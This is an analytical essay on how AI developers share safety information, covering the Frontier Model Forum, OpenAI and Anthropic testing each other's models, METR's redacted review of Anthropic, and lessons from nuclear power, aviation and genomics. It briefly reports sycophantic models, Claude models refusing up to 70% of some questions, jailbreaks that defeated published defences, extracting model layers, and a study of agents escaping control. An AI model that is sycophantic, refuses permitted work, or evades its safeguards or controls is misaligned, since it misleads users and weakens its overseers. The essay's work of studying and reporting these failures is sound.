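| Exchange through an industry body | Member companies | Each company | Details that attackers could use |
| Testing a rival's models | Both companies, then the public | The company that ran the tests | Training methods and unreleased models |
| A joint paper | Everyone | Every coauthor's employer | Whatever any employer wants left out |
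| An outside evaluator | The evaluator sees internal records, and the public sees its conclusions | The company, which can redact the report | Trade secrets and security details |

### The Frontier Model Forum

The main industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit founded in 2023. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that the Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the member companies signed an agreement to share certain information about their most advanced models. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, sharing is voluntary, and the Forum spent about a year working out its scope with the companies' experts and lawyers.

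The agreement covers three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards); threats, such as signs of an attempted break-in; and dangerous capabilities, including help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared all three, along with collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. Sharing is useful because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, and a private warning lets both companies fix the problem before attackers learn of it.

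Outsiders can't tell how much the companies share, because the full agreement isn't public. A forum comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, notes that outsiders also don't know whether or how the Forum enforces the agreement. A member could read everyone else's warnings and contribute little. The three categories of weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities also leave out much of alignment research, such as a training method that makes models more honest. The comment suggests that the Forum could be used to share such work too, since a company's lawyers might let rivals see a paper that they wouldn't let journalists see.

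Companies share most readily when it also protects their business. *Frontier Model Forum*, an online article that cites Bloomberg, reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese developers who copy their models by training on the outputs. No Chinese company belongs to the Forum, and neither does xAI, so some developers that might repeat members' mistakes get no warning through this agreement.

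### Testing each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Each gave the other access with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and both published their results on 27 August.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and found that the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were overall at least as well aligned as its own, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much too willing to help simulated users with requests such as planning a terrorist attack. Every model from both companies except o3 was somewhat sycophantic, agreeing with users when it should not have. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's instructions conflicted with them, but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused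 to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more things up.

The exercise put each model through tests its developer had not designed, which reduces the danger that every company relies on the same flawed check. The companies also published some unflattering results about themselves. But each company knew its own models better, which made fair comparisons difficult, and both had released newer models by the time the results came out. Neither company let the other test unreleased models or see its training methods.

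Commercial rivalry limited trust between OpenAI and Anthropic. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying the team had broken its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests. A company that wants to test a rival's model therefore needs the rival's permission, which the rival can withdraw.

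### Joint papers and a public pledge

Researchers from rival companies also write papers together, as they did for the 2017 RLHF paper and the 2025 warning about monitoring models' reasoning. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), with coauthors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks. The researchers defeated most of them more than 90% of the time, although the papers introducing the defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. All the companies can use a result like this, and publishing it gives none of them an advantage.

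Rival developers can also handle an awkward disclosure by publishing a joint paper. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, most of them from Google DeepMind and universities, showed how to extract one layer from each of two OpenAI models for less than $20. They warned OpenAI, which changed its service to make the attack harder, and an OpenAI researcher became a coauthor. They published the weakness but, at OpenAI's request, left out the size of a third model.

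The weakness of joint papers is that they commit nobody to anything. The 2025 warning, for instance, did not prevent Google's training accident.

Governments joined the effort through the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries signed, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so a signer that waits six months to send an alert has not clearly broken its promise. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta belong to the Forum, which suggests they object less to sharing than to promising it publicly, though they may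 have had other reasons for not signing.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

The deepest access any outsider is known to have had came in the autumn of 2026, when METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the project from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed staff about fifteen times and examined data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the company's own use of AI. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. According to Markus Brinsa's article *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

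METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that METR found no shortage of data or computing power holding Anthropic back, and ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause.

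The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

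A reader with only these numbers could therefore believe that research had barely sped up or that it had almost tripled. METR was more confident because it had seen more evidence, but it wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR kept the right to state its conclusions and to disclose that redactions affected them.

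### Were the redactions justified?

Anthropic said it removed information that could speed up other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, because anyone who worries that AI is advancing too fast should not want to publish what speeds it up. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also mentions malicious users and commercially sensitive facts about training and computing power. Even numbers alone could do harm if Emery-Xu and colleagues' model of technology races is right, since a rival that learns it is close behind may cut corners.

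The redactions may also have been necessary for the assessment, because a company that had to publish everything it showed an evaluator would show the evaluator much less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them for this reason.

The main argument against the redactions is that Anthropic decided alone what could stay in, and the secrets that might speed up its rivals also make it money. It was about to sell shares to the public at the time. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could cost it access to companies in future, so even an honest evaluator has a reason to soften its criticism. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion, although a rough percentage would hardly have helped a competitor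 build a model.

Anthropic's August risk report shows what can happen when a company chooses which evidence to publish. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Nobody could have discovered this gap from the public version, which is a good reason to have evaluators examine the evidence rather than leave it to the company.

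Readers had to take less on trust in earlier reviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents would escape control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that an older model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but called the company's evidence inadequate. It noticed, for example, that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". How much a company redacts probably depends on the subject, and few subjects are more sensitive than the speed of its research.

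A company could show its full evidence to an outside body without publishing it. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. The company refused, again because disclosure could help other developers. On 4 December, Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied that this was a reason not to publish the assessment, but not to withhold it from a committee that would treat it as confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December. Byrne has the better argument, as long as his committee can keep the assessment confidential. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to go further and subpoena the company.

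Evaluators also have to keep secrets from each other. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers on a project may know which company's unreleased model they are testing. As is usual with compartmentalisation, a METR researcher who sees a fault at one company may be unable to mention it to a colleague working with another. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is also an attractive target for attackers. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole a key to its account for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

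### Nuclear operators who had to pay for each other's accidents

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and turned off the emergency cooling. They realised their mistake in time, and the reactor was running at only 9% power. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. Nobody had told the operators there about Davis-Besse. They made the same mistake at nearly full power, and about half of the core melted.

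American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. It collects reports of incidents and sends the lessons to every plant. It also inspects and grades plants, using teams that include staff from other utilities. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but the utilities' chief executives learn them at a private meeting, where a bad grade is embarrassing. The industry's insurer also charges badly run plants more.

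Emergency shutdowns, a common measure of how smoothly reactors run, fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the government also tightened its rules and operators gained experience over the same period.

The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because utilities believed that another accident anywhere could shut down the whole industry. American law also requires the owners of all the other reactors to contribute if a serious accident costs more than a plant's own insurance covers.

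Peer pressure didn't always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner didn't fix the problems. In 1987 the government closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's directors, and the company's top executives left. The threat of closure gave INPO's private criticism much of its force.

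AI companies share some of this risk, since a disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict laws for all of them. But they have no common insurance fund, and no regulator can close a badly run AI laboratory as easily as the nuclear regulator can close a plant. They also compete fiercely, whereas most utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly. Competition may matter less than it seems. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared reactors that utilities sold to competitive power companies with reactors they kept, and found no sign that the sales made plants less safe. By the time of those sales, however, INPO and the regulator were well established.

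INPO gave its incident reports to the government on condition that officials kept them confidential. A campaign group sued for their release, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could keep them secret. AI companies could address the dispute over METR's evidence by giving unredacted assessments to a regulator on similar terms.

### Pilots who can report their own mistakes

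A missed warning also led to confidential reporting in aviation. On 1 December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly done the same on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

Since 1976 pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before anyone else sees the reports. If the aviation regulator learns of a violation some other way, it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence, provided that they reported it to NASA within ten days, did not break the rules on purpose and had a clean record for the previous five years. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

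The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year, but because reporting is voluntary, that number doesn't measure how often mistakes happen or how many crashes the system has prevented. Denmark provides better evidence that protection from punishment encourages reporting. When it introduced protected reporting for air traffic controllers in 2001, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, an increase surely too large to be explained by more mistakes alone.

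AI developers have no comparable immunity. A California law, SB 53, has required them since January 2026 to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state can keep the reports confidential, but a company that reports an incident may still face a lawsuit over it. The law also focuses on serious events, so it will leave out many near misses like the one at United.

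Full immunity for companies would be a mistake, because they could escape the consequences of a reckless decision by reporting it. An engineer who accidentally applies a penalty to the wrong text is more like a pilot who makes an honest error. Lawmakers could protect the engineer and prevent plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence, while leaving the company liable for any harm. They could also have the reports sent to a body that doesn't regulate AI companies, just as pilots send theirs to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines.

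### Genome scientists whose funders insisted

In February 1996 the leaders of the public Human Genome Project met in Bermuda and agreed that laboratories would post any assembled stretch of DNA longer than about 1,000 letters online within 24 hours, before publishing a paper or applying for a patent. Scientists normally keep data to themselves until they have written about them, but under this agreement a rival could use a laboratory's results before the laboratory did.

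Scientists followed the rules largely because the rules had the support of the project's main funders, the US National Institutes of Health and Britain's Wellcome Trust. A laboratory that hoarded its data risked losing its grant, and it had few other sources of funding because the same few funders paid for most of the work.

Williams's findings on Celera's restricted genes give some idea of how valuable this openness was. The rules did not bind Celera, which downloaded the public data and combined them with its own. The public project could not freely use Celera's data in return. Open sharing with a secretive rival can therefore help the rival more than the party that shares.

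Frontier labs are funded by investors and customers, who have little reason to demand that the labs publish safety research. Governments and charities could require publication of the university and nonprofit research they fund. They could also ask companies to publish in exchange for something the companies want, such as a government contract or access to a public supercomputer. Releasing findings daily would be reckless for a new jailbreak, but it would suit many failed experiments and ordinary test results.

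### When sharing looks like a cartel

Competition law makes companies nervous about talking to rivals. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty forbid agreements that restrict competition. Exchanging information can break these laws if it helps companies coordinate prices, output or product plans.

A warning about a jailbreak carries little antitrust risk, because it reveals nothing about prices or plans. Sharing forecasts of the next model's capabilities is riskier, and an agreement to delay a model until everyone finishes a safety test could look like a cartel agreeing to restrict output. Companies would face the same problem if they tried to coordinate the slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in September 2026. Each company can slow down by itself, but it has much less reason to if the others don't.

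American guidance has become less clear. In 2014 the two federal competition agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break competition law, and in 2015 Congress added an explicit exemption for it. That exemption lapsed in the autumn of 2025, and Congress initially renewed it for only a few months. It covers information about cybersecurity, but not other safety findings, such as evidence that a model deceives its developers. In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described some arrangements they would not normally challenge.

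The law is probably less of an obstacle to sharing ordinary safety findings than companies' lawyers fear. The Forum's agreement has operated since 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published their tests of each other's models. But lawyers still have reason to be cautious, because they get no reward for approving a harmless exchange, and approving an illegal one may cost the company a great deal of money. Frontier Model Forum (2026) called in May for clearer frameworks and legal protections to encourage sharing. A narrow exemption could list the kinds of findings that companies may exchange, exclude prices and release dates, and require companies to keep records that the authorities can inspect. Without such records, companies could use safety as a cover for dividing up the market.

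### Employees who report risks

Employees can pass on a warning that their company would rather keep quiet, if they can bear the consequences. Until 2024, departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists revealed it.

California's SB 53 forbids large AI developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to someone in the company with the power to act. This protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer in another role who finds a problem may have to rely on older, more general laws. SB 53 also requires these developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered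 breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. A bipartisan bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025 proposed similar protection for AI workers nationwide.

California's protection still doesn't cover employees who tell private evaluators like METR, a gap that matters more since the OpenAI dismissals. Lawmakers could add approved evaluators to the list of people employees may safely tell. Some companies might respond by keeping evaluators out, so the change would work best if the law also required companies to let them in.
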